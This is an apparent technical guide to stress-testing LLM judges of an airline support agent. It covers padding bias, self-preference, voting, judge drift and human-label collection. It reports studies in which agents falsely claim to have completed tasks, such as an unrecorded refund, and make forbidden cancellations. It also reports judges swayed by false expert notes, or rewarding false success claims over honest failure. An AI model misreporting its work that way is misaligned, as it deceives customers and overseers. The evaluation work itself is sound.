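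*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) builds such tests without human labels. It damages a copy of a good response in a known way, so the original is better by construction, and asks the judge to choose between the two in both orders. In one version, the damaged copy repeats some of its own sentences, so the worse response is also the longer one.

KC ran the text version on a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). These are too few cases to establish a difference between the languages with much confidence. But they suggest that a small judge can still favour padding, and that an airline serving passengers in several languages should test its judge in each language.

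*BabelJudge* also combines its measures into a single reliability score:

R = (0.6a + 0.4c) × (1 − 0.8|Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 max(0, 2v − 1))

Here a is the share of choices that went to the original, c is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, Δ is the difference in win rate between the two orders, and v is the share of padded copies that the judge preferred. The last bracket reduces the score only when v is above one half, so a judge that chose the padded copy 45% of the time would not be penalised by that bracket. KC suggests 0.65 as a minimum score for deployment, but the airline would learn more from looking at a, c, Δ and v separately.

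To test agent judges for trajectory-length bias, KC proposes appending redundant repeated steps to a trajectory and measuring how often the judge prefers the longer version. The airline could repeat a booking lookup several times in the record and ask the judge again whether the refusal was misleading. The verdict should stay the same, because the extra lookups waste a little time but give the passenger no false information.

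The padding must not change the property being judged. Repeating a sentence four times might make a message harder to follow, and a clarity judge would then be right to mark it down. A one-sided version of the test still works. If a vague refusal fails, the same refusal with its vague sentence repeated must also fail.

### Checking that the judge notices real damage

A judge that always answered PASS would get a perfect score on almost every test so far. The airline therefore also needs changes that should alter the verdict, and it can use KC's method of damaging a good example to make these too.

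KC defines nine alterations to an agent's trajectory. One inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist, to test whether the judge notices undefined tools. Others reverse or offset an argument's value, or remove a required argument. The rest swap one tool's name for another, add a nonsense argument, drop a step, change a tool's result, cut the session off halfway, or pad it. KC measures how often the judge prefers the unaltered trajectory, overall and for each type of alteration.

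*BabelJudge* reports no results for these agent tests, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are. KC warns that a judge that scores well on text may prefer a trajectory that sounds smoother even though its tool arguments are wrong. That seems plausible given Im's example of the forbidden cancellation with the polite ending, but it is still a prediction.

Code can catch undefined tools, missing arguments and some wrong values, so the airline needn't use the judge for those. To test the judge on questions that only it can answer, the airline should damage the meaning of a good reply. In a refusal that says "you booked it five days ago", it can change "five" to "two" without changing the booking record. The verdict on false beliefs should then change from PASS to FAIL. Deleting the reason from a clear explanation should do the same to the verdict on clarity. If the verdicts stay at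 PASS, the airline has found a serious fault in the judge without needing human labels.

A person needs to quickly check damage that is introduced automatically. A step removed at random may have been unnecessary, and the judge would then be right not to change its verdict.

### Hiding or changing the author's name

Running an agent and its judge on the same model is convenient, but the judge may show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own output or that of related models.

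Comparing a judge's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work doesn't show whether it favours itself, because its own work may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw comparison can be. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this thirty times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Nobody wrote any stories, so the judges couldn't recognise a writing style.

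Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. When Chae and colleagues controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after reproducing four well-known studies of self-preference with a control for how uncertain the judge is about the answers it compares. On average, that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the reported effects lose statistical significance.

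Evidence from medicine points the other way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer with how a panel of other models ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, even after controls for the order of presentation and for how generous each judge was overall. The bias extended to answers from other models in the same family, and it persisted in seven of eight judges when the researchers removed the rubric. Hiding the names of the models did not reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judge was told which model had written each answer.

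Both findings can be true. The medical judges read full answers, so a familiar style or a claim they would have made themselves could affect their verdicts. A model that is wrong about a drug may repeat the error in an answer and later approve it as a judge, where a model from another developer would mark it wrong. Chae and colleagues' design removes most of what could cause such a bias. Refusals are written text, so the medical study is probably more relevant to the airline.

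Telling a judge who made a selection can also change its scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The same selections scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under the "own" label, depending on the quality being scored. All ten judges showed this effect, and who had really made the selection made no significant difference.

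The airline should therefore remove any mention of the agent's model from what the judge sees, because it costs nothing. To look for a bias that survives this, it needs refusals from two agents and at least one outside judge. Suppose a judge from the same family as the airline's agent passes 90% of that agent's refusals and 80% of those from an agent built on another developer's model. Outside judges pass 84% and 78% of the same refusals. The family judge is 6 points more generous to its own family and 2 points more generous to the other agent:

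(90 − 84) − (80 − 78) = 4

Differences in quality and general leniency cancel out, leaving 4 points of apparent favouritism. Choosing a judge from a different developer may reduce this but isn't guaranteed to remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves, so the concern extends beyond a judge's own output.

### Adding a false note about the outcome

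In a working system, a judge's prompt rarely contains only the record of what the agent did. It may also include a flag from a preliminary check, a reviewer's comment or the customer's complaint, and any of these can suggest a verdict.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong. Their four judges had tools to run code, query databases and open the files the agent had changed. The tasks came from five datasets, each with a deterministic checker that supplied the right answer. The researchers ran each judge three times without a note and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite conclusion.

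The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the record overturned about 10%.

In one case an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the rows, spot-checked some of them and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the work with 0.7 confidence because "the expert has independently verified failure".

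Brown and colleagues found that the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% of the harmful verdict changes by Claude Sonnet and 75% of those by Claude Opus. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason for the new verdict. A panel of three language models sorted the changes into these categories, so the percentages depend on LLM judges, although the researchers compared a sample with human annotations.

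A judge that can't check something for itself should give an expert's opinion some weight, and in the experiment the note also corrected 30% of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet had got wrong. But neither point justifies deferring to the expert when the judge has counted all 200 rows itself.

Asking the judge to investigate more may not make its verdicts more consistent. The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often on runs where they investigated more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and may only mean that a judge keeps looking when the note contradicts what it finds. The two open models showed the opposite pattern.

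A claim in the note that something was true had far more effect than an instruction to check it, and confident wording had more effect than tentative wording. The note had about half as much influence in the middle of the trajectory as in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success.

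Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet. The best was a single line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the judge is. If a judge is right on 80 cases out of 100 and a note contradicts every verdict, then without the extra line, the judge changes 18% of its 80 correct verdicts to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its 20 wrong ones, a net loss of about 8 correct verdicts. With the line, it loses 4 correct verdicts and gains 2 or 3, a net loss of about 2. Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the line had to counter when they wrote it, so the airline should expect less benefit from it.

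Keeping such notes out of the prompt is simpler. The airline's judge of refusals doesn't need a complaint flag or a satisfaction score. It does need the list of blocking rules computed by code, and if that list is wrong, the judge will probably accept it. The airline can test this by putting a false note, and separately a false list, into the prompt for a few dozen stored refusals. Without labels, it can't tell harmful changes from helpful ones, but it can count how many verdicts change to match the false information.

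### Changing the judge model or its version

Judge models can rank systems almost identically and still disagree about individual cases. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, used four judge models from several developers to rank the systems it tested. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means complete agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compared four judges on 517 individual attempts at coding problems, and some of its chance-corrected agreement figures are only around 0.4.

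The two studies differ in subject as well as method, but part of the contrast is expected, because a ranking averages over many cases and disagreements on single cases largely cancel out. Looram and colleagues' total scores stayed stable for the same reason, even though individual verdicts changed. Several judges may serve the airline equally well if it only wants to know which of two agents is better, but if it sends individual refusals to a reviewer, the choice of judge determines which ones the reviewer sees.

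A public leaderboard is a poor way to choose a judge. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by how well they agreed with each benchmark's labels, and the order changed a lot between benchmarks. Their abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but their full table shows a shift of 15, for Llama 3.3 70B, which came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at or near the top on every benchmark.

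Some of this movement in rank means little, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench were close together. All 21 had a Cohen's kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. Their scores on JudgeBench ranged more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also measure different abilities. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the response people prefer, and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one. The airline might reasonably use a different model for each of its questions, since the one about false beliefs is closer to what JudgeBench tests and the one about clarity is closer to what MT-Bench tests.

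A model's name doesn't fully identify a judge either. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which large proprietary models were the most reliable judges of code, while smaller or open models often accepted incorrect programs. *CodeJudgeBench*, however, found that small models that reason at length before answering, such as Qwen3-8B, could outperform non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. Norman and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning in their study, and it had the worst position bias of the models they tested. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the airline should treat a changed reasoning setting as a change of judge.

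Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues collected their data within five weeks and describe it as a snapshot for this reason. To catch such changes, the airline can run the judge every week on the same set of refusals and compare the share of verdicts that change with the share that changed when identical calls were repeated on a single day. If 3% of verdicts normally change and one week 12% do, the judge has changed, and any shift in the agent's pass rate that week may be due to the judge.

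### What voting can and cannot repair

An unstable judge invites an obvious remedy, which is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of five is right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct calls. Their sum is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 0.84, for p = 0.7 and about 0.16 for p = 0.3.

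| Chance that one call is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts favours the verdict the judge gives more often. This reduces random error on cases the judge usually gets right, but makes a wrong result more likely on cases it usually gets wrong.

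A set of refusals will contain both cases the judge usually gets right and cases it usually gets wrong, so average accuracy can rise while majority voting makes the judge worse on the second kind. Suppose 100 refusals include 80 ordinary ones, which the judge gets right 90% of the time, and 20 that are polite but misleading, which it gets right 30% of the time. One call per refusal gives 72 + 6 = 78 correct verdicts on average. A majority vote of five calls gives about 79.3 + 3.3 = 82.6, but the judge now catches only about 3 of the 20 misleading refusals instead of 6.

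Voting also changes few verdicts when a judge nearly always gives the same one on repeated runs. Im's judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so a vote of any size would be expected to change at most 1.8% of the verdicts. Raising the temperature would make the verdicts vary more, but only by adding random error that the vote then has to remove.

Varying the calls to a judge is more useful than repeating the same call. Two calls with the candidates in opposite orders can cancel a preference for the first position, whereas fifty calls in the same order would only repeat it. Using several wordings of a question can also reduce the effect of any one phrase.

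A panel of different models extends this to faults the models don't share. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* concludes that a panel is a safe default when nobody yet knows which judge is best for a task, though knowing the best judge is better. The arithmetic above would overstate the benefit because it assumes the votes are independent, and models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a courteous goodbye could lead all five judges on a panel to pass the misleading refusal.

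## How often judges of agents agree with people

LLM judges can agree with one another and all be wrong, so researchers also need to compare their verdicts with people's. In published comparisons for judges of agents, agreement ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance. Judges tend to agree with people least when asked whether a whole session went well, and most when the question is narrow and can be answered from the record.

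### Four evaluators on the same episodes

Im's study is the closest to the airline's situation. It uses all 50 airline tasks and 40 of the retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two agents, one built on GPT-4.1 and the other on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted every task three times in each of four set-ups. The set-ups put different gates before the agent's database writes, as part of a separate experiment. Four evaluators scored each of the resulting 2,160 episodes (90 × 2 × 4 × 3).

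| Evaluator | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| Native scoring | The benchmark's stored answer: the correct final database and the required actions |
| LLM judge | The conversation and the tool log |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the policy document |
| Boundary evaluator | Whether the task called for a database write, and whether one happened |

Both judges ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which gave two verdicts per episode. Split verdicts counted as a pass. The boundary evaluator uses a rule and doesn't call a model.

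The plain judge repeated its own verdicts reliably but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that native scoring had failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague, a product manager at the same company, independently labelled 120 of the episodes. They saw the policy, the full conversation and every database write with its result. They did not see any evaluator's verdict, the name of the agent's model or the benchmark's stored answer. They answered three questions about each episode:

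- Task correctness: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly turn down an illegitimate one?
- Policy compliance: did the agent keep to the policy?
- Commitment correctness: did the agent change the database when it should have, and leave it alone when it shouldn't?

The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.686 on task correctness, 0.477 on commitment correctness and 0.306 on policy compliance. The policy figure comes from a second attempt. After the first, the annotators agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so that an agent that had corrected its own slip would count as compliant. Raw agreement then rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.306, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They met to settle the remaining disagreements,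 which affected 62 of the 120 episodes.

Im had chosen the 120 episodes to cover different patterns of disagreement between evaluators, and weights the results so that they estimate agreement over all 2,160:

| | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
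| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On task correctness, the judge beat a rule that approves everything by less than two points. On policy compliance, none of the four evaluators beat that rule. The people also had trouble judging policy compliance, so Im does not rank the evaluators on it.

### Nearly all the judge's errors were passes

Im's task-correctness results are given as shares of all episodes. They convert to a false-pass rate of about 92%, as calculated earlier, and a false-fail rate of only about 3% (1.8 / 56.8).

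A pass from such a judge provides very little information about whether an episode was handled correctly. Overall, 56.8% of episodes were handled correctly, compared with 58% (55.0 / 94.9) of those the judge passed.

The sample contained 11 forbidden writes, episodes in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. The plain judge and the judge given the policy both passed all 11. Both had read shortened transcripts, with each tool result cut to 600 characters and the whole transcript capped at 12,000, so Im reran both on the complete text. The plain judge then passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy again passed all 11.

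People confirmed 22 of the airline episodes as correct refusals, and the judge failed only one of them. This doesn't show that it can recognise a good refusal, because a judge that passes about 95% of all episodes would pass about 21 of any 22.

### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model that reasons before answering. All judges in this table read complete transcripts. The two rates are for task correctness, converted from Im's shares as before.

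| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, Sol is an improvement. It agreed with people on task correctness in 73.7% of episodes, and its errors were evenly split between false passes and false fails, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes.

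Giving the policy to Sol, the strongest judge, made it catch every forbidden write but also made it far too strict. It marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct on all three questions, and its agreement with people on task correctness fell to 58.0%, about where the small judge had started. The policy had made no difference to the weaker judges.

Some of those 40 may have arisen because the annotators and the judge applied different standards. The annotators had decided to forgive slips that the agent corrected, while a judge given the policy may fail an agent for any skipped step. Im cites research on the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of state-changing calls broke the policy even though the final database was correct. We can't tell from the counts alone how many of the 40 were slips of that kind.

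This result matters because the airline's judge needs the policy to answer the question about false beliefs. The airline also plans to give the judge the list of blocking rules that code has worked out, which should leave it less to interpret than Sol had. That may prevent the overstrictness, but Im didn't test it. The airline should compare the false-fail rate with and without the policy in the prompt before choosing.

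### How much weight Im's numbers can bear

The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this follows almost directly from how Im defines them. An episode counts as a forbidden write if people judged the commitment wrong and the agent made a write that the task didn't call for, and the boundary evaluator fails every episode with such a write. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which people judged the commitment wrong. Native scoring caught 40 of these, Sol without the policy 34, the boundary evaluator 24 and the original small judge 8. Most of the boundary evaluator's misses were writes that the task called for but the agent got wrong, for instance in content or timing.

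Unlike the judges, the boundary evaluator also receives the benchmark's annotation of whether a write was expected. A live service has no such annotation, but for cancellations the airline can compute it from the fare rules if the customer's reason has been recorded correctly.

With only eleven cases, a judge that passed 6 could have a true pass rate anywhere between about 23% and 83%, even if the cases were a simple random sample. One of the two people who labelled the episodes had designed the study, and the other worked for the same company. To check whether the meeting had shaped the results, Im recomputed them using only the labels the two had agreed on independently. Native scoring and the boundary evaluator still beat the judge on task and commitment correctness.

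All three judge models come from one developer, and two of them date from April 2025. The figures for all 2,160 episodes come from GPT-4.1 mini alone. The false-pass rate of 92% therefore describes one small model with one prompt, and the rate can be much lower with a different model, as Sol's 30% shows.

### Leniency in judges of web agents

Researchers had seen judges overrate agents before. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites to shop, post on forums or manage office tasks. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

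Precision is the share of the trajectories a judge passed that experts also passed, and none of the 12 judges reached 70%. At 70% precision, 30% of the trajectories a judge passes are failures. The paper describes this as 30% of trajectories being wrongly marked successful, which leaves out that the 30% covers only those the judge passed. The best judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the trajectories that experts passed. Suppose experts passed 300 trajectories out of 1,000. The judge would pass about 249 of those and, with 69.8% precision, about 108 of the 700 failures, a false-pass rate of about 15%. That is still high enough to distort a measured success rate, but it is far below the 92% for Im's small judge.

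The leniency also varied between agents. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts passed 42% of the sessions by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33% of those by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. The GPT-4o judge passed 50% and 53%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent slightly ahead. Someone comparing two agents therefore can't assume that a lenient judge raises both pass rates equally.

Some of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. A user asked one agent for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated this in its reasoning. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

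The benchmarks' own code-based scoring rules erred in the opposite direction, by rejecting too many successful trajectories. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that experts passed. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. This supports using code to check outcomes stored in a database field, but being wary of using it to check sentences.

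These judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But newer work has again found that judges tend to accept an agent's own account of what it did.

### Confident claims that nothing supports

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either. Among 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, agents failed 1,730 tasks and claimed success on 616 of them.

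Advani asked five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The test set contained both true and false claims of success. Advani measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

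No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Telling the judge to review the conversation turn by turn didn't help, and neither did giving it a checklist or the benchmark's full description of what the task required. The best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message in place, so the message explained some of its low score, but not most of it.

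Advani also compared false claims of success with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't do what the customer wanted or passed the case to a human. The agent had failed in both groups, but three of the judges rated the honest failures as more likely to be failures, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that tuned its agent to score well with such a judge would be rewarding it for falsely claiming success rather than admitting failure.

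A much simpler program did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to appear in closing messages that make false claims. If reviewers could read only 10% of sessions, the sessions it picked would include 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for those picked by the best judge.

Part of that advantage may come from Advani's labels, which relied on patterns such as "has been processed" in the same closing messages. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Masking the most telling words hardly changed the program's score, and it still worked without the closing message, so it wasn't merely reproducing the labelling rules. But when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score dropped to about 0.67. The airline would have to train its own program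 and retrain it as its agent's phrasing changed.

### Why a judge that catches 45% of faults may be detecting almost none

Im cites a related finding from Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, that judges caught 45% of the defects in trajectories whose outcome was correct. That figure overstates how well the judge did.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk in which a fixed script handles every request correctly, then put one fault into each of 300 copies of those runs. The labels are therefore correct by construction and don't depend on human opinion. In some copies the agent skipped the eligibility check before a refund, and in others it looked up a product that doesn't exist. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

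The judge flagged 45% of the faulty runs that still ended in the right refund or the right handover, but it also flagged 33% of the clean runs. When Mohammadi paired each faulty run with the clean run it came from and subtracted the clean runs' flag rate, the difference was 4.8 percentage points. For most of the faults, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge had no evidence of the fault, and its apparent successes were false alarms on runs that happened to be faulty.

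The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It caught 77% of the faults that left the outcome intact and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The instruction mattered too, since a judge that saw every step but was told to report only faults in the reply missed many of the wrong lookups.

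The fault most relevant to the airline is an invented claim in the agent's reply, which this judge usually missed. In 50 runs, the script did everything correctly and then added one of four invented sentences to its reply. The judge caught one of these, an apology that promised a voucher, 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one run it missed, the reply said "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no subscription appeared anywhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

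Injected faults are more clear-cut than real ones, so Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk for 60 sessions. A rule-based checker flagged 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of the 13. In the 7 it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. These replies were much like the false claims in Advani's data.

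Some judges are too strict. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the step-by-step instructions flagged 397 of Mohammadi's 400 runs, including every clean one. Sol also erred towards failing runs when it was given the policy. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict depends on both the model and the prompt, so a team can't assume either without measuring it.

### Where judges do agree with people

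Several studies from 2026 report much better agreement. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used an LLM judge to classify whether one agent had carried out another's request, approved it, refused it or done nothing. Two of the paper's authors labelled 50 cases from the raw transcripts and settled their differences without looking at the judge's answers. The judge matched their labels in 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.97. Kappa was somewhat lower, at 0.83, for whether a favour had been requested or volunteered.

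*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, had people check 100 trajectories against specific criteria. Its LLM judge agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each part of a task and reports kappas between 0.84 and 0.92.

Each figure has a weakness. The Helpful Agent sample is small, and the people who wrote the study labelled it themselves. In iPrefBench only one person labelled each trajectory, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises its kappas. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain the large gap between these results and Im's. A more likely explanation is that these judges had narrow questions or explicit criteria, whereas Im's judge had to decide whether an entire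 episode had succeeded without being told what success required.

Agreement falls when the question calls for more judgment. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluated agents that try to explain how parts of a neural network work. Kappa between judges and people was 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of the agents' final output, but 0.48 on whether an agent's plan for testing its explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on the plans.

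*Counsel* (2026) reports a similar drop in agreement between parts of the same verdict. People reviewed judges' critiques of customer-service agents on τ-bench and of coding agents. They agreed with the strongest judge about 88% of the time on where the agent had gone wrong, but only about 65% of the time on the reasoning. Seeing the critiques may have made the reviewers more inclined to agree than people working from the trajectory alone.

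How a judge reads the record can also affect how often it agrees with people. On 128 phone-agent trajectories in *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that assessed the whole trajectory agreed substantially with people, while one that graded steps in parallel was more lenient, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.61. Mohammadi's more successful judge also checked each step, but it did so with access to the full record.

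A judge can also appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and a judge looked for several kinds of failure in transcripts of agents working together. For one kind, invented values, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.398, while the judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.707. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because a majority of four cancels out some of each person's quirks, and a fifth expert would probably also agree with it more than with any one colleague.

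### What carries over to courtesy and clarity

None of these studies measured whether a refusal was clear or courteous. Much of the worst evidence concerns judges overlooking actions recorded in the log, such as a forbidden cancellation. That is a good reason to check such actions with code, as the airline already does, but a judge that misses a wrongful database write might still recognise a confusing sentence.

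Whether the leniency carries over depends on its cause. If Im's judge passed forbidden writes only because it lacked the facts, the problem would largely disappear when all the evidence is in the messages. But the small judge passed them even when given the policy and the complete transcript, and Advani's judges did poorly even with a full description of the task. There must be another cause, plausibly a bias towards confident, polite prose. Such a bias would be worse for the airline's soft requirements than for its fare rules, because code can't be used to judge the prose.

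Judging clarity is most like judging other questions on which people differ, such as whether a test plan is sound or, in the study by Norman and colleagues, which answer people prefer. Judges agreed with people only moderately on both. The airline's wording narrows the question to whether a passenger could say why the agent won't cancel. The good results for narrow questions suggest that this should help, but nobody has yet shown how much.

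The closest evidence on false beliefs is the invented sentence about the subscription. The judge passed the reply even though it had the whole record, which contradicted the reply or failed to support it. However, Mohammadi had asked the judge to check the agent's steps, and didn't try a separate question that compares the reply with the record, as the airline's second question does. Before relying on that question, the airline can add many different invented promises to stored refusals and count how many the judge catches. The variety matters because Mohammadi's judge caught one of its four invented sentences every time and almost never caught the other three.

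## Collecting human ratings to compare the judge with

The airline needs a reference set of human ratings to measure how well its judge does on the airline's own refusals, because published figures can't show this. People also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so the airline has to measure how often its raters agree before it counts every mismatch with the judge as the judge's error.

### Who should rate

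The judge's two questions need different raters. Recruited travellers or staff from another department should answer the one about clarity, rather than an experienced ticketing agent, for the same reason that the clarity judge sees only what the passenger saw. The airline can have them write down the reason for the refusal before they choose PASS or FAIL, as a quick check that they understood it. The false-belief question needs someone who knows the policy well.

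Hamel Husain, as summarised by Willison (2024), advises finding one domain expert to answer a yes-or-no question about each case and write a critique explaining the answer. He prefers one expert to several because one person's standard stays consistent. Collecting critiques is worthwhile because they can supply borderline examples for the judge's prompt. But with only one rater, the airline can't tell whether a competent colleague would have answered differently.

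If having two people rate every case is too expensive, the second person can rate a subset. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second independently labelled 100 of those.

### Which refusals to rate

If 5% of refusals are misleading, a random sample of 200 refusals will contain only about ten of them. The airline can find more by oversampling refusals that look suspicious, as long as it records how many refusals each sampled one represents.

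Suppose the agent refused 10,000 requests last month, and in 1,000 cases the passenger asked again after the refusal. The airline rates 150 refusals from each group:

| | All refusals | Rated | People failed | Of those, judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger asked again | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 12 |
| Passenger did not ask again | 9,000 | 150 | 6 | 4 |

Each rated refusal in the top row stands for about 6.7 refusals (1,000 / 150), and each one in the bottom row stands for 60. Human raters marked 22% of the sample as failures, but the weighted estimate for the whole month is (60 × 6.67 + 6 × 60) / 10,000, or 7.6%. Weighting raises the judge's false-pass rate from 24% (16 of 66) to 42%, because the judge missed most of the failures in the bottom row, which represents a much larger group.

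That 42% is also uncertain because it depends heavily on six refusals. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each case's weight, shows how much the weighting reduces precision. Here the 66 failures give about as much precision as 24 equally weighted ones. The airline should therefore rate more refusals from the larger group, even though most of them will be fine.

Selecting cases by the judge's verdict is another way to find errors, and the results need to be weighted for the same reason. The sample must include plenty of cases the judge passed, because only those can be false passes.

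### From first ratings to final labels

The steps below largely follow Im's procedure:

1. Write a rating guide, try it on a refusal outside the sample, and then freeze it.
2. Prepare a packet for each refusal with the evidence its question needs. Leave out the judge's verdict, the name of the agent's model and the group the refusal came from.
3. Have at least two people rate every refusal without discussing it.
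4. Calculate their agreement separately for each question.
5. If agreement on a question is low, hold one meeting to clarify the guide. Both people then rate that question again for every refusal, independently.
6. Discuss the remaining disagreements and write down a reason for each agreed label. Allow "unresolved" as an outcome, and keep the original labels.
7. Freeze the final labels before comparing them with the judge's verdicts.

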